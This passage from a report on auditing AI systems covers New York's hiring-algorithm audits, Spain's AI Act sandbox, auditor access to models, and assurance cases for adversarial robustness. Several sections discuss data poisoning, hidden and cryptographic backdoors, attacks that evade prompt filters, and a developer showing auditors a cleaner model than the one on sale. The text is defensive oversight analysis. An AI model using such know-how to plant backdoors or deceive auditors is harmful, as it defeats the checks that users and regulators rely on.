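*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of 116 audits published up to early November 2024. Its lead researcher works for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group. In this set, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, because each audit contains many ratios and a few low ones can be spread across many audits.

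Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditors left some applicants out of the calculation because their race or sex was unknown. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If those 50 were all women and the software rejected them, it advanced 45 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. If it advanced them all, it advanced 95 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 1.27. Women could therefore be at a large disadvantage, or at none, when the published ratio is 0.9.

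Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the ratios in every audit that stated how many applicants lacked race or sex data. In the extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked this data for the vast majority of applicants.

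The agency that enforces the law did little to correct such faults. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the agency's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency had not consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

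### What carries over to robustness

Local Law 144 does not require an auditor to attack a system, look for poisoned data or test the software under changed conditions, so these studies cannot show how often a robustness audit misses a fault. But many of the failures came from how people organised the checks, and a robustness audit could fail in the same ways.

Auditors calculated impact ratios differently, even though the calculation takes only a few divisions. They chose different comparison groups, so 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out. A robustness audit involves many more choices, including the attack, its permitted size, the number of tries and the measure of success, so two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

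One remedy is to set the audit criteria in advance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) derives such criteria for the New York law and treats governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a sound bias calculation. The same order makes sense for robustness audits, since an auditor who does not know where the data came from cannot choose a realistic poisoning test. The framework's developers have published audits under the law, so they have an interest in more extensive audits.

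The choice of test data matters just as much. The city allows auditors to use "test data" when there are too few records of real applicants, and some auditors used a random-number function to create scores that provide no information about the software. A robustness auditor who tries only attacks that the provider already blocks would learn almost as little.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. A hospital should be just as careful about relying on robustness tests from other hospitals, because the Epic sepsis model's results varied widely between sites.

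The AI Act avoids some of New York's problems. Its main duties fall on providers, who normally control the training data, whereas most New York employers lease their software and cannot give an auditor direct access to its data. A provider can still decide that its system is not high-risk, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* lists a procedure for authorities to deal with such decisions. New York's agency depended on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain if they do not know that software rejected them.

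Providers also have less reason to hide a bad result in confidential documentation than in a public report. However, outsiders cannot repeat the check as the New York researchers did, so its reliability depends heavily on the authority's competence. An authority could test its competence by having a second team re-examine a random sample of its files, as the Comptroller did.

### Trial assessments in Spain

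Spain has rehearsed the AI Act's checks in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies work on products under official supervision. According to AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, the sandbox included twelve high-risk systems from six sectors: essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products. The companies received training and advice and went through simulated conformity assessments.

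AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* calls the sandbox a "theoretical testing environment", which limits what the simulations can prove. The companies were selected for the project and had expert help, so they may have been better prepared than an ordinary provider. A stronger trial would hide known faults in some systems, such as duplicated test images, false loan records and a backdoor, and count how many the assessors find. It should report results separately for each type of fault, because an assessor who reliably finds duplicates may never find a backdoor.

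The sandbox also produced guides that providers can use until the harmonised standards are ready. One of them, by AESIA (2025), deals with cybersecurity under Article 15. It asks the provider to:

- list the system's assets and the people or organisations that interact with them
- work out how they are connected
- identify the weaknesses of each asset
- put security controls in place
- review regularly whether the controls work

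The guide covers attacks that Article 15 does not name, including side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from a system's response times or power consumption, and attacks that overload the system. It calls for organisational as well as technical measures, and has annexes on staff training and access to data. This helps address the gap that Nolte and colleagues found in Article 15, although the guide is not legally binding.

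Accuracy and robustness are covered in separate guides, so a provider that followed only this guide would prepare for attacks but not for changes such as a new scanner. The guide also contains a self-assessment questionnaire. If a provider answers "yes" to a question about poisoned data, an inspector still needs to see the test that supports the answer.

There are few solid figures on the cost of these checks, and the Commission's 2021 estimates were only modelled. Sandbox participants could provide better figures by recording the hours they spend on each requirement, preferably counting the free advice they receive as a cost. For surveys of how ready providers are, it also matters who paid, because a consultancy that sells compliance services benefits if companies look unprepared.

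### How much an auditor needs to see

New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An auditor with little access may only be able to send the system inputs and read its answers.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model miss too much, because they see how it behaves only on the inputs they thought of. With access to the parameters, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, and so find successful attacks much faster. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether harmful behaviour suppressed by earlier training returns. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training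 data and the developer's own test results, which can help them decide where to look.

Backdoors are especially hard for audits to find. An auditor who tries a million of the 125 trillion possible three-word triggers at random has about a one in 125 million chance of finding the right one. Access to the model's parameters improves the odds, except for backdoors hidden by cryptographic methods. For an auditor checking for data poisoning, a record of who supplied the data may therefore be more useful than the model itself.

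The main objection to giving auditors wider access is that it creates new risks. Each extra copy of a model's parameters gives thieves another chance to steal them, and anyone who has the parameters can prepare white-box attacks. Wider access could also expose any medical records or trade secrets in the training data. An auditor who can change the data could poison it.

Casper and colleagues respond that developers can grant the access and still control it. An interface could let auditors run calculations on the parameters without downloading them. For more sensitive work, auditors could use a secure site on the developer's premises, and contracts could impose penalties for leaks, much as they do in financial auditing. Read-only access would remove most of the risk of tampering.

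These are convincing responses to the risk of theft, but the developer controls the remote interface and could connect it to a model with fewer problems than the one on sale. An auditor could reduce this risk by buying access as an ordinary customer and comparing the two systems' answers to the same questions.

Standard forms would make the records easier to examine. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) propose four "cards" that describe a system's intended use, data, model and operation. They interviewed certification bodies and tried the cards on three applications. The proposal predates the final AI Act, but an inspector could still use the cards to decide which data to request. Because the provider fills in the cards, they are weak evidence on their own.

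### Linking claims to evidence

An inspector with full access may receive thousands of pages without learning why the provider thinks its system is robust. In an assurance case, the provider sets out this reasoning as a structured argument. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and links each to evidence. It also records "defeaters", which are facts that would make a claim false or undermine its evidence.

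The credit-scoring company in the earlier invented example could build one for the claim that its system withstands poisoning through the data broker's file:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains fewer than 100 false records | Lenders confirmed all 300 records in a random sample | A lender answered without checking its own files |
| With 100 false records, an attacker gets at most 1% of rejected applications approved | Testers who knew the defence got 0.4% approved | Someone finds a more effective combination of details |
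| Both results are up to date | The company has used no new file since the tests | The broker delivers another file |

The table shows an inspector that the second claim matters only if the first is true, and that the evidence for the first is inconclusive because a random sample can miss false records. It also shows when the company must repeat its work.

An assurance case can be well organized and still omit the most important threat. This one has no claim about the other 490,000 records, which a dishonest employee of the company could have altered. Inspectors should therefore look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

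In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) present two assurance cases for language models. The first covers a model that translates computer code. Its evidence includes tests of whether the translated program does the same thing as the original and a search for common security holes. One defeater, or reason the argument could fail, is that an attacker might use complicated cases the safeguards do not cover. The second covers ordinary language, where it is harder to test whether an answer is acceptable. It relies on filters that reword suspicious prompts or block unusual strings of text, and it lists attacks that these filters may still miss.

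Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks will succeed, so they want developers to update the assurance case after each incident. This suits the AI Act's requirement for risk management throughout a system's life better than a one-time certificate does. However, the two cases only illustrate the method and don't test whether assurance cases help inspectors find faults. They also cover only models that receive no further training, because new training could invalidate the earlier evidence.

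### New audit measures in the United States

Three recent US measures give outside auditors a larger role. Starting in 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditing.

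Of the three, the Illinois audits have the most potential to cover data integrity and security, because an auditor who returns every year can check whether controls on training data have weakened. Much depends on the audit criteria. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own published promises, a developer that promised nothing about poisoned data cannot fail on that point.

A registry identifies auditors but does not itself add a check of data or security. It would be more useful if it also recorded serious faults that auditors had missed. The White House accord could cover both data and security, but a company can narrow its audit without breaking any law.

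The Illinois law and the accord also focus on the largest developers. A small company that sells credit-scoring software to banks would probably fall outside both, even if a broker's employee had planted false records in its training data.
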